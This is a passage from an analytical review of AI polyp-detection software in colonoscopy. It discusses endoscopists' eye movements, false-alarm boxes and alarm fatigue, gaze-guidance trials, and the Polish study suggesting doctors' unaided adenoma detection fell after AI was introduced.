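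The participants in Würzburg were also not steering the endoscope. In a real examination, where the doctor looks influences where the camera goes, so a drop in active searching might matter more than it does on video. Controlling the endoscope while watching the screen is also more demanding, which might make it more tempting to leave the searching to the software. But responsibility for a patient may make doctors more careful than volunteers watching clips.

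Troya and colleagues mention deskilling as a possible consequence of their findings. But each participant used the boxes in only one session, so the experiment could not show whether months of use would make someone worse at searching without them.

### Gaze and detection

Changes in eye movement matter to patients only if they affect which polyps doctors find. Looking at the edges of the picture should help. As the camera moves backwards through the colon, new tissue enters the picture at the edges and recedes towards the centre, so a polyp on the wall is usually closest and looks largest near the edge.

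Lami and colleagues tested this idea in 2018 during live colonoscopies without AI. According to Sivananthan and colleagues, 18 endoscopists wore eye-tracking glasses for two minutes while withdrawing the scope, and the researchers divided the screen into a three-by-three grid. Endoscopists who spent more time looking at the outer squares tended to have a higher polyp detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one polyp. The correlation was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.62 when the researchers centred the grid on the opening of the bowel instead of the middle of the screen.

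Experience also seems to shift people's gaze outwards. In a comparison of 20 novices and 14 experienced endoscopists watching a withdrawal video, 23.0% of the experienced group's fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) were at the periphery, against 13.4% of the novices'. The experienced group also looked more at the left side of the screen as the camera passed a sharp bend there that is hard to see properly.

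In an older, conflicting study of 11 endoscopists, those who looked more at the centre had higher ADRs, with a correlation of 0.67. Sivananthan and colleagues suggest that the small sample and early methods may explain the conflict, but Lami's sample was not much larger. Correlations between doctors are weak evidence in any case, because someone who scans the edges may also steer better or clean the bowel more thoroughly, and find more polyps for those reasons.

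*Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* (Ishibashi, Okusa and colleagues, 2025) studied 158 colonoscopies performed by five experts at one Japanese hospital. A tracker below the monitor recorded the doctors' gaze every 30 milliseconds. The researchers excluded the time spent examining and treating polyps, since a doctor who has found one will stare at it. They then compared the 83 examinations in which the doctor found an adenoma with the 75 in which the doctor found none.

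| Average during the search | Adenoma found | No adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze on the bottom row of a six-by-six grid | 13.7% | 9.6% |
| Gaze on all the outer squares | 17.9% | 16.2% |
| Eye movement per 30 milliseconds | 29.9 pixels | 33.3 pixels |

The difference for the outer squares as a whole could be due to chance, but the differences for the bottom row and for eye movement were statistically significant. Doctors found adenomas more often in examinations in which their eyes moved less, which complicates the Würzburg result. Each Würzburg clip lasted equally long with and without boxes, so people whose eyes travelled a shorter distance also moved them more slowly. Eye movement differed by 10% between the two groups of examinations in Japan, about as much as eye travel fell in Würzburg's false-alarm clips.

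Ishibashi and colleagues offer a reason why slower might be better. People need roughly 100 milliseconds or more to perceive what they are looking at, so a gaze that leaps across the screen could pass over a small lesion without registering it. They calculate that at 30 pixels per 30 milliseconds the gaze still crosses the whole width of the picture in 1.23 seconds. (One crossing traces a single line, though, and leaves most of the picture uninspected.)

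The evidence that slow eye movement helps doctors find adenomas is thin. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding one were 4.6 times higher when the average movement was under 30 pixels, but the uncertainty range runs from 1.03 to 20.3. Sivananthan and colleagues also cite an early, very small comparison in which experts moved their eyes faster than trainees. Detection may depend on whether a doctor's gaze moves slowly over the bowel wall or stays on the middle of the screen, and eye travel is equally short in both cases. The fall in eye travel in Würzburg therefore doesn't by itself show that doctors searched less well.

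### A tone that guides the eyes

Randomised trials provide stronger evidence that gaze affects detection, because the researchers deliberately changed where doctors looked. The Japanese recordings came from one such trial. *Optimal visual gaze pattern of endoscopists for improving adenoma detection during colonoscopy* (Nagai, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2024) assigned 189 patients to four groups. In three of them, an audible alert prompted the doctor to look towards the edge of the screen. The target area was the outer ring of a four-by-four, five-by-five or six-by-six grid, depending on the group. A finer grid has a thinner ring, which keeps the gaze closer to the edge.

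Doctors found an average of 1.82 adenomas per colonoscopy with the six-by-six grid and 0.59 in the group without alerts. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 68.9% with the grid and 30.8% without alerts. The groups averaged fewer than 50 patients, and small trials that find a threefold difference usually overstate it.

A larger trial, EYE-SIGHT, found a more modest gain. AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes the trial, in which 18 endoscopists at four Japanese institutions examined 400 patients. An eye-tracker on the monitor followed the doctor's gaze across a five-by-five grid. With guidance, the doctor heard a high-pitched tone while looking at any of the 16 outer squares and a low-pitched tone while looking elsewhere. In the comparison group, the tone stayed the same.

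| EYE-SIGHT result | With gaze guidance | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| ADR | 53.3% | 39.2% |
| Share of patients with any polyp found | 66.5% | 47.2% |
| Gaze on the outer squares | 33.7% | 25.8% |
| Observation time | 8.4 minutes | 8.0 minutes |

The tone depends only on where the doctor is looking. The system does not analyse the tissue, so the doctor still has to find and recognise every polyp. It can't raise a false alarm about a bubble, and it encourages the doctor to search areas with lesions that CADe would leave unmarked as much as any other area. A CADe box directs attention to one place and gives no help with lesions elsewhere.

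The extra detection seems to have come from the change in gaze. Doctors who initially looked at the outer squares less than 26% of the time shifted their gaze and found more adenomas, while those who started at or above that level did not improve. The sound alone can't explain the result, because both groups heard a tone. But the doctors knew when they were receiving guidance, and some may simply have tried harder.

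The 14-point rise in ADR is larger than the eight-point rise in the 44 pooled CADe trials, but the doctors and patients differ too much to rank the two methods fairly. With gaze guidance, doctors found more flat adenomas and more adenomas measuring 5 to 9 mm but, as with CADe, no more lesions of 10 mm or above, advanced adenomas or sessile serrated lesions. The trial excluded doctors with an ADR below 25%, who might have the most to gain.

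Doctors can look at a polyp and still miss it. In the still-image experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, 73% of the trainees' misses and 55% of the medical students' were polyps they had looked at, so the more experienced group's errors were more often failures of recognition. A box around the polyp might correct such errors, but a tone can't. Ishibashi and colleagues suggest combining gaze guidance with CADe, which could in principle help both when doctors don't look at a polyp and when they look but don't recognize it.

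EYE-SIGHT makes the concern about attention narrowing more plausible without confirming it. A shift in gaze of about eight percentage points towards the edge came with a substantial rise in detection, so a similar shift towards the centre could plausibly lower detection. However, Troya and colleagues did not report whether the boxes moved people's gaze towards the centre. They also worry that trainees who learn with boxes may never develop the habit of looking at the sides and bottom of the screen, a "bottom U" that Lami and colleagues had linked to better detection.

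### Eye tracking during live examinations with AI

It is practical to track doctors' eyes while they steer the endoscope. Before CADe was on sale, Dik, Hooge and colleagues had ten endoscopists each perform two colonoscopies while wearing a mobile eye-tracker (*Measuring gaze patterns during colonoscopy*). Researchers have since begun to do the same with AI running.

The clearest live result so far concerns false alarms. *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy* (2026) tracked endoscopists' eyes as they watched paired videos and during real examinations. False boxes frequently drew their gaze in both settings and held their attention well after disappearing from the screen.

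This affects one of the Würzburg recommendations. Participants looked at boxes lasting less than a second for only a quarter of the time they were visible, and Troya and colleagues suggested that developers consider suppressing them. If a box can hold a doctor's attention after it disappears, the case for removing brief false alarms is stronger, because a flash that a doctor barely looks at could still interrupt the search.

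These live findings confirm that boxes redirect attention during real procedures. They don't show how doctors search when no box is visible, which is crucial for judging whether AI narrows attention. *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy* cites a randomised trial, *Impact of computer-aided detection on endoscopist's gaze-shift distance during colonoscopy*, that looks at how far the doctor's gaze moves, a measure close to the one used in Würzburg.

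*Eye-tracking dataset of endoscopist-AI teaming during colonoscopy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides recordings that would allow a more detailed analysis. They include 80 segments of live withdrawal, 43 with CADe and 37 without, as well as recordings of senior and novice endoscopists, nurses and graduate students watching stored videos in both conditions. Researchers could use them to check whether the changes seen with video also appear when the doctor is steering the scope. However, the live segments show different stretches of bowel, so a difference between those with and without CADe might come from the patients or the doctors as well as from the software.

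A Dutch study also compared live colonoscopies with and without CADe. Radboud University Medical Center (2022) registered it as NCT05619614 and enrolled 52 participants between June and November 2024. The endoscopists wore eye-tracking glasses, and the main outcome was their average viewing time for each area of interest. This would show where they looked, unlike the eye-travel figures from Würzburg. The study was observational, so the doctors or patients in the two groups may have differed in other ways. The centre does not appear to have published its results.

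## False alarms: how doctors respond to wrong boxes during an examination

False alarms are common in colonoscopy with computer-aided detection (CADe), but doctors ignore most of them. Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *Computer-aided detection-assisted colonoscopy*, had experts check every false alarm in 40 recorded withdrawals from a randomised trial. They counted an average of 27.3 per colonoscopy, or 2.4 a minute. Doctors spent extra time on only 1.6 of these, about five seconds each, which lengthened the withdrawal by about 1%. The figure for another product was similar in *Comparing the number and relevance of false activations* (2022), where 1.8 false alarms per colonoscopy needed a closer look.

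These figures probably understate how much false boxes distract doctors, because video of the colon shows when the camera lingers but not where the doctor is looking. If a box on a harmless fold drew the doctor's eyes away from the far side of the screen for half a second, Hassan and colleagues would have recorded no time lost. Live eye-tracking has shown that false boxes can hold a doctor's attention even after they disappear.

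### What causes false alarms, and how to count them

Most false alarms come from folds in the bowel wall. In *Benchmarking definitions of false-positive alerts during computer-aided polyp detection in colonoscopy*, Holzwanger, Bilal and colleagues (2020) ran CADe software on recordings of 62 colonoscopies from Costa Rica. Folds caused 91.8% of the 1,635 false alarms, bubbles caused 5.6%, and stool and other things caused the rest. The software produced 36.5 false alarms per colonoscopy when the bowel was only fairly or poorly clean, compared with 23.7 when it was cleaner.

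The count depends heavily on how long a box must last to qualify as a false alarm.

| Shortest box counted | False alarms in 62 colonoscopies | Per colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Any duration | 1,635 | 26 |
| 0.5 seconds | 137 | 2.2 |
| 1 second | 26 | 0.4 |
| 2 seconds | 3 | 0.05 |

(Holzwanger and colleagues give 1.8 per colonoscopy for the half-second threshold, but their total only adds up if that figure leaves out the longer boxes.)

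The researchers recommend counting only boxes that last at least two seconds, because that gives the doctor time to rinse away a bubble or flatten a fold with air. But this excludes false alarms that disappear sooner because the doctor did that work. One of the researchers consults for the software's manufacturer. The researchers also added the boxes to the recordings afterwards, so the doctors never saw them. A doctor who saw a box and paused to check the marked fold could keep the box on the screen longer.

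In *Frame-by-Frame Analysis of a Commercially Available Artificial Intelligence Polyp Detection System*, Brand and colleagues (2022) checked GI Genius on every frame of 111 colonoscopies. They counted 101 false alarms per colonoscopy, most of which lasted only one or two frames, according to the review *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma*. The trial *Automatic Quality Control System and Adenoma Detection Rates During Routine Colonoscopy* reported 1.3 per colonoscopy. Comparing products by these counts makes little sense unless the researchers used the same videos and the same definition of a false alarm.

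Doctors have good reason to ignore a box that flashes only briefly. The recordings from Costa Rica contained 95 polyps and about 17 false alarms for each one, so a doctor who dismissed every box would have been right about 95% of the time. Boxes that last are probably much more reliable, since only 26 of the false ones lasted a second or more.

Boxes on real polyps flicker too. In Brand's recordings, GI Genius marked all 118 polyps at some point, but in only 48% of the frames in which they were visible. Hiding all boxes that lasted fewer than six frames would have removed 86% of the false alarms. But any minimum above three frames would have made the software miss some polyps, especially flat ones.

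Some false alarms are reasonable, since experienced doctors also suspect tissue that turns out to be normal. In *Advanced computer-aided detection system exhibits no more false positives than experienced endoscopists*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared detection software with experienced doctors using images from 116 patients and found that the software raised no more false suspicions than the doctors.

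### The game-controller experiment

Van Berkel, Opie and colleagues (2022), in *Initial Responses to False Positives in AI-Supported Continuous Interactions*, studied how endoscopists react to a marker while they control the video. They recruited 21 endoscopists in London (7 consultants, 11 specialist trainees and 3 nurses). Each participant used the joystick on a game controller to play 14 ten-second colonoscopy clips forwards or backwards. Pushing the joystick harder sped up the clip, and letting go paused it.

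The researchers added a circle to every clip to imitate an AI prompt. In six clips it surrounded a polyp, which was obvious in three and subtle in three. In the other eight it surrounded bubbles, mucus, a wrinkled bit of bowel wall or a diverticulum (a small pouch in the wall). Participants pressed one of two buttons to indicate whether they thought the circled object was a polyp.

Participants slowed down abruptly whether the circle was right or wrong. They slowed 0.3 seconds after a false circle appeared and 0.5 seconds after a correct one, though they stayed slow for longer when there was a polyp. The initial interruption therefore seems much the same for both, probably because people have to look at a marked object before they can dismiss it.

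Participants took an average of 19.4 seconds to decide correctly and 27.1 seconds to decide wrongly. The clips lasted ten seconds, so participants must often have paused or gone back. Some needed more than a minute to dismiss a false alarm. A confusing clip would produce both hesitation and mistakes, so the longer times for wrong answers don't show that hesitation causes mistakes.

In 14.1% of the answers on clips with a polyp, the participant wrongly said that the marked object was not a polyp, even though they had as much time as they liked to decide.

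Van Berkel and colleagues also asked what participants would have done next in a real colonoscopy.

| Marked object | Look more closely | Wash the area | Use enhanced imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubbles | 74% | 88% | 36% |
| Diverticulum | 55% | 31% | 36% |
| Mucus | 83% | 88% | 48% |
| Wrinkled wall | 88% | 55% | 50% |
| Obvious polyp | 76% | 59% | 92% |
| Subtle polyp | 91% | 76% | 86% |

These answers suggest that false alarms create a lot of extra work, but in the recordings that Hassan's team analysed, doctors spent extra time on only about one false alarm in seventeen. This may be because people say they would be more thorough than they are in practice. The London researchers also chose convincing false alarms, whereas most false alarms in real examinations are brief flashes.

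Participants did not consider false alarms a great hindrance. One trainee said that wrongly marked areas are still worth washing and inspecting, but a nurse endoscopist worried about being wrong when dismissing something the AI had marked. More experienced participants found the prompts less helpful and more of a hindrance than less experienced ones did.

The experiment is seriously limited because participants had to judge whatever the circle surrounded, which they could hardly do without slowing down, whereas a doctor in a real examination can ignore a box and move on. Every clip also had a circle, so some participants might have slowed down for the same mucus or polyp anyway, and nobody knows how many of the polyps they would have dismissed without a prompt. Nor can 14 short clips show how someone responds after many false alarms over a day of colonoscopies.

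### Two systems with different false-alarm rates

In *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems*, Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied false alarms in real patients. Eight experienced endoscopists at a screening centre in Seoul performed colonoscopies on 3,047 people, about half without CADe and the rest with one of two systems, A or B. The systems looked the same on the screen and both marked all 80 polyps in a video test, but A produced many more false alarms.

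| | No CADe | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with a false box, in the video test | – | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| False alarms per minute, in the video test | – | 3.28 | 1.24 |
| Adenoma detection rate (ADR) | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Patients with only unimportant tissue removed, as a share of those who had anything removed | 23.8% | 29.2% | 21.3% |
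| Unimportant lesions removed per colonoscopy | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Only system B improved the ADR. After adjustment for age, sex and inspection time, the ADR was 11% higher in relative terms with B than without CADe, and 17% higher with B than with A. Doctors inspected the bowel for an average of 7.6 minutes with either system, so A's extra false alarms did not noticeably lengthen the inspection.

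Chung and colleagues conclude that A led to more unnecessary removals, because the share of patients from whom doctors removed only unimportant tissue was 26% higher than without CADe, after adjustment. But this measure leaves out unnecessary removals from patients who also had an important lesion, such as an adenoma, which makes the results harder to interpret. A system that helps doctors find adenomas in more patients will score better even if doctors remove just as much harmless tissue.

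The last row of the table avoids this problem and shows that doctors removed about as many unimportant lesions with B as with A. With B, though, more of those lesions came from patients who also had something worth removing. More patients underwent a removal for nothing with A. Of all patients, including those who had nothing removed, 19% had only unimportant tissue removed with A, compared with 15% with B and 15% without CADe.

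### Whether doctors stopped heeding the boxes

Chung and colleagues think A failed because of a "crying wolf" effect, in which repeated false alarms make people pay less attention to real ones. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. Chung and colleagues cite a study in which 80% of the alarms during heart operations led to no treatment. Staff who hear such alarms all day can start to ignore or silence them.

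If this happened with CADe, doctors would accept a smaller share of the polyps that the software correctly marked. The ADR with system A is consistent with this, because doctors who ignored every box but otherwise searched as usual would have the same ADR as they do unaided, and 43.4% is close to 44.3%.

The removals fit that explanation less well, because a doctor who ignores boxes should not remove more harmless tissue because of them. The increase was concentrated among doctors whose ADR was above 40%. Their patients were 35% more likely to have only unimportant tissue removed with A than without CADe. The doctors' ADR was 9% lower with A, though that drop could be due to chance. These doctors seem to have taken the boxes seriously. The false alarms may have distracted them from searching elsewhere, which would also lower detection but is a different problem from ignoring correct prompts.

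The two systems differed in more than their false alarms. The developers trained A on images of 3,121 polyps and B on images of 8,756, using only sharp frames for B. System B might therefore recognise more of the subtle polyps that doctors overlook, and a test on 80 polyps could easily fail to show this. The researchers also did not randomise patients. Six of the centre's twelve examination rooms had CADe, and doctors used it only for patients who went to those rooms.

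Nobody recorded whether doctors ignored correct boxes or responded to fewer of them as the months passed. Reduced attention to important alerts is therefore a plausible guess, though *The Crying Wolf Effect in AI-Assisted Colonoscopy*, the team's online summary, presents it as a finding.

Evidence from GI Genius, another product, suggests that many false alarms need not cancel the benefit of CADe. In *Direct comparison of multiple computer-aided polyp detection systems*, GI Genius put false boxes on 2.75% of frames in its first version and 3.80% in its second. Papachrysos and colleagues measured 4.1% and 4.4% for two versions. System A's rate of 3.2% is within that range, yet GI Genius raised ADR in the large VA study. The comparison is rough because the test videos differed, but it suggests that something besides the number of false alarms held system A back.

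The duration of the false boxes could be part of the answer. In the 50 minutes of polyp-free video, A produced 117 false boxes that lasted between 0.1 and 1 second, while B produced only 11. B produced more flashes shorter than a tenth of a second, 41 compared with 22. Chung and colleagues suspect that doctors hardly notice flashes that short but stop to judge slightly longer ones. They did not design the study to test this.

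### Living with the boxes

Heinlein describes three ways in which the German doctors used AI during examinations. In one, technology-driven use, the doctor follows the boxes and tends to act on them. One head of department said that examinations took longer with AI because "we have to biopsy all of them", meaning the lesions that only the software had detected. In another, experience-driven use, the doctor's own judgement comes first. A trainee said that "you just have to quickly disregard" many of the software's suggestions.

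In the third pattern, which Heinlein calls interrupted integration, the AI disturbs the examination so much that the doctor has to stop or switch it off. During one colonoscopy, a specialist praised the software for helping when concentration fades after several procedures, and compared it to "having 10 extra eyes". A few minutes later she said, "These bounding boxes are getting on my nerves," turned it off and carried on without it.

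In another examination, a trainee and a nurse couldn't agree on whether a marked area was a polyp. They injected salt water under it to make its outline clearer, which took several attempts, while the software kept marking both the area and the syringe. They then called in a specialist, who looked at the screen and said it was not a polyp. An alarm like this takes far more than five seconds to resolve, but an average across 40 colonoscopies can easily hide it.

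Correct boxes and alert sounds can also irritate doctors. One trainee complained that the marker stays on the screen and gets in the way while the doctor is trying to remove the polyp. At Stanford, Watkins and colleagues found that 12 of the surveyed doctors had turned off the software's alert sound, and 43% were bothered by boxes on things that weren't polyps. In *Real-time colorectal polyp detection using a novel computer-aided detection system (CADe)*, three of eight endoscopists found the repeated sounds annoying. The boxes in that study appeared on a second monitor and had often disappeared by the time a doctor looked over.

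Heinlein saw no consistent link between a doctor's seniority and how they used AI, and the same doctor could shift from one pattern to another. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues did find one when they interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists for *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026). Early-career doctors often responded to every alert, including alerts for tiny growths that may not matter, and did not feel overloaded. Mid-career doctors searched for themselves, used the software as a safety net, and had learned to ignore false alarms. Most late-career doctors had stopped using it. Several tried it again every few months but still found it disruptive.

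The study had 13 participants across three career stages, so the differences could easily reflect who happened to take part, and Barkun and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The London experiment offers some support, since experienced participants there also saw less benefit in the prompts. But at Stanford, doctors with high and low ADRs were about equally bothered by false boxes. And in Seoul it was the doctors with higher ADRs who, when using system A, removed only harmless tissue from more of their patients, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that strong performers simply ignore the boxes.

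### Accepting wrong boxes and dismissing correct ones

Frequent false alarms may lead some doctors to check and remove too much because they are afraid to overrule the software. Others may become so used to dismissing boxes that they dismiss a real polyp.

The best evidence that people accept wrong boxes comes from the Würzburg experiment, in which participants more often mistook normal tissue for a polyp when it had a box around it. Evidence from real examinations is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues note that the harmless tissue doctors removed more often with AI in the pooled trials consisted of hyperplastic polyps. These are real polyps, so a box around one is not a false alarm, even if the doctor might have done better to leave the polyp alone. Chung and colleagues likewise counted small hyperplastic polyps as unimportant tissue, together with removals in which the laboratory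 found no polyp. Only the removals without a polyp would show that a doctor had believed a false alarm.

There is less evidence that doctors dismiss correct boxes because of earlier false ones. Participants in London did call some marked polyps harmless, but the experiment was too short for alarm fatigue to develop and had no comparison without prompts. Among the surveyed Stanford doctors, more disagreed than agreed that colleagues had ignored the boxes. Researchers could test this by recording colonoscopies together with the boxes and checking whether doctors pass over more marked polyps after a run of false alarms.

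ADR counts adenomas that a laboratory has confirmed, so it can fall when a doctor dismisses a correct box but doesn't change when a doctor removes healthy tissue. A doctor who switches the software off avoids both errors but loses any help with polyps they would have overlooked.

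## The Polish study: unaided detection fell after AI was introduced

At four endoscopy centres in Poland, doctors' unaided detection rate apparently fell after the centres introduced computer-aided detection (CADe). Before CADe, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the months after its introduction, on days when the software was off, the same doctors found at least one in 22.4% of patients.

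Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, reported the drop in unaided detection and suggested that regular use of AI had made the doctors worse at working without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, identifies no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI, so the direct evidence it found is limited to 1,443 colonoscopies from one autumn and winter.

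### AI days and non-AI days

The four centres belong to ACCEPT, the trial that may eventually show whether CADe prevents cancer. ACCEPT is planned to include about 220,000 participants in Europe and Japan, according to the University of Oslo's *Quality of cancer screening programmes*. Each centre introduced ENDO-AID, a CADe system made by Olympus, between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether it used AI, with the processor switching on automatically for AI days and off for the others.

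ACCEPT concerns screening, but the schedule also applied to patients who came for other reasons, such as symptoms or a check after earlier polyps. Budzyń and colleagues reviewed the records of these diagnostic patients and compared colonoscopies done without AI in two periods of about three months, one before AI was introduced and one after.

They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software, and any doctor who did not work in both periods. The remaining 19 were 16 physicians and three surgeons, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them. (The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* attributes the fall especially to less experienced doctors. That is a mistake, since every doctor in the study was experienced.)

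| Colonoscopies without AI | Before the introduction | After the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate (ADR) | 28.4% (226 of 795) | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Adenomas per patient with at least one | 1.91 | 1.92 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Colonoscopies in which the doctor found cancer | 6 | 8 |

The adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell by 6.0 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5), a drop that chance alone is unlikely to explain. Adjusting for age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding barely changed the result. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower once AI had been introduced (odds ratio 0.69, range 0.53 to 0.89). The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy also fell, but that drop could be due to chance.

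Doctors found advanced adenomas as often as before. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, finds the cancer figures somewhat reassuring for patients and points out that cancers and large polyps are easier to spot than small ones. But the reassurance is limited because the rates correspond to only about 49 advanced adenomas before and 41 after, and the uncertainty range includes a fall of almost half.

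The number of adenomas found per patient with at least one is weak evidence against careless searching. A doctor who searches less carefully should miss some adenomas in patients who have several, which would lower this number. It stayed the same, and the decline came from fewer patients having any adenoma found. That is closer to what would happen if fewer of the later patients had adenomas. But the estimate is uncertain by about a third of an adenoma either way, a margin large enough to hide the drop that careless searching would cause.

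### Where the fall was largest

The ADR fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts. (The later figures here come from subtracting the earlier counts from the study's totals.)

| Centre | ADR without AI, before | ADR without AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) |
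| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) |

The overall result depends most on Centre 3. Without it, the combined ADR of the other three centres fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a drop that could just about be due to chance.

The result also depends heavily on the five female doctors, whose ADR fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's ADR fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger in female endoscopists, but these five also started with a much higher ADR than the men and ended at the same rate.

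Budzyń and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the differences between centres. One is that centres with low starting rates have less room to fall. The other is that the high starting rates were partly luck and later drifted back towards normal (regression to the mean). Siddique concludes, more worryingly, that the best performers are at the greatest risk of deskilling.

Chance is enough to explain why Centre 3 fell further than Centre 2, but it is a poor explanation for the overall fall. The centres were in the study because they had joined ACCEPT. Regression to the mean should have raised detection at the two that started low, but it did not rise at either.

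Most of the individual doctors also had a lower ADR after AI was introduced, and only four had a higher one. The study's leaders told GI & Hepatology News that the size and consistency of the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". But the average doctor contributed only about 42 colonoscopies before and 34 after. With so few, a doctor whose true ADR stayed the same would still show a change of more than ten percentage points about one time in three. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University who was not involved in the study, made a similar point to the same outlet but still called the result "certainly a signal".

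Similar declines across the centres are weaker evidence for deskilling than they appear, because anything else that lowered detection across Poland that winter would have caused them too.

### What else changed that winter

The Polish study had no comparison centres that carried on without AI, so nobody knows how detection at its centres would have changed without it. The VA study included such centres, which let its researchers account for changes unrelated to the software.

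Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, argues in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work could have lowered detection, because doctors had less time or were more tired. Hurried doctors would have withdrawn the colonoscope faster, but the researchers had no withdrawal times to check this. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also considers the missing withdrawal times important.

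The doctors may not have been nearly twice as busy, though. The extra diagnostic patients took the place of screening patients, who don't appear in either count. The four clinics' first-period counts are also strangely even, at 197, 198, 199 and 201, which is unlikely if each clinic included every eligible patient over about three months. If the researchers instead collected about 200 patients from each, the totals exaggerate the increase.

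The patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower the adenoma detection rate (ADR), but the share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues stress that the ADR fell despite the rise in men and a rise in sedation from 77% to 82%. But in their data, sedation had no detectable link with the ADR, and age mattered more than sex. The odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, and 1.8 times as high in men as in women.

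Statistical adjustment only partly corrects for this. The model grouped patients as under 60 or 60 and older, so a 61-year-old counted the same as an 80-year-old. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 35% of patients in the first period and 40% in the second. Zhou expects some distortion to remain after adjustment and finds it unclear whether all the later patients without AI were randomly assigned to that group.

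A change in the mix of patients probably does not explain the whole fall. When the researchers grouped patients by the reason for their examination, the ADR fell in all five groups, though no single drop was statistically significant. It also fell among women of all ages and men under 60, but hardly changed among men aged 60 or over, who tend to have the most adenomas.

Johan Hulleman, who studies reliance on AI at Manchester University, pointed out that nobody knows how many polyps the patients really had (*Research suggests doctors might quickly become dependent on AI*, NPR, carried by Michigan Public, 2025). An ADR can fall because doctors miss more adenomas or because there are fewer to find, and telling which would have required a second examination of the same patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the two periods were in different seasons.

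### Detection was also lower with AI on

After AI was introduced, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients (186 of 734) on days when they used it. That was three points higher than on non-AI days in the same months, but lower than the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced. The difference from the earlier period was not significant after adjustment (odds ratio 0.80, 0.63 to 1.02), and the difference between AI and non-AI days could also be due to chance.

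Across AI and non-AI days combined, the adenoma detection rate after AI was introduced was 24.0%, 4.5 points below the earlier rate. This is probably the most informative figure in the study, because it limits what could have caused the fall. Whatever lowered detection on the non-AI days may also have affected the AI days.

A change in patients or workload could explain the fall in unaided detection. Suppose the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were rushed, so that the adenoma detection rate (ADR) without AI would have been 22.4% even if the software had never been installed. AI then added three percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which ENDO-AID raised the ADR by about 20% in relative terms. The same increase would raise 22.4% to about 27%, close to what the doctors achieved with AI, but would raise the earlier rate of 28.4% to about 34%. On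 this reading, the software worked more or less as usual and the doctors lost no skill.

Alternatively, doctors may have come to rely on AI and searched less carefully whether it was on or off. The boxes would have made up for part of the loss, but only on AI days. This would also explain why detection was highest before AI, lowest on non-AI days and in between on AI days.

But the second reading requires a particular kind of carelessness. Bhuta told GI & Hepatology News that AI would weaken polyp detection specifically only if it made doctors pay less attention. Yet a doctor who stopped searching the screen and waited for boxes would still find most visible polyps on AI days, since Olympus software marked more than nine in ten in the benchmark by Papachrysos and colleagues. The benchmark probably overstates the software's performance, but a lapse in attention alone is still unlikely to push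 the ADR with AI below the rate without it.

For that to happen, doctors would also have had to withdraw the colonoscope faster, look behind fewer folds, or dismiss many correct boxes. They may have done so, but the study has no withdrawal times or video recordings that would show it.

If detection on AI days really was below the earlier rate, a general cause such as patients or workload is the better explanation, because it needs fewer assumptions. The uncertainty range is too wide to be sure that it was. If the true ADR with AI was about 28%, a general cause has much less support, and a loss confined to non-AI days becomes more plausible. The six-point drop could also come partly from the patients and partly from the doctors.

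### Whether trials overstate the benefit of AI

Budzyń and colleagues conclude that randomised trials could overstate the benefit of AI if the same doctors examine both groups of patients, because using AI on one group could make the doctors perform worse on the group examined without it.

In the Polish study, the apparent effect of AI on the adenoma detection rate (ADR) depends on the baseline. After AI was introduced, the ADR was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it. The same doctors' ADR had been 28.4% before the introduction, so AI would seem to have raised the rate by about 3 percentage points compared with the later baseline, or lowered it by about as much compared with the earlier one.

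In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori mention that many non-randomised studies, unlike the trials, have found no benefit from CADe. This difference would be expected if their argument is right, because a study that compares AI with the period before it was introduced would not have a weakened control group. But publication bias could also produce the difference, as could extra effort by doctors who know they are in a trial.

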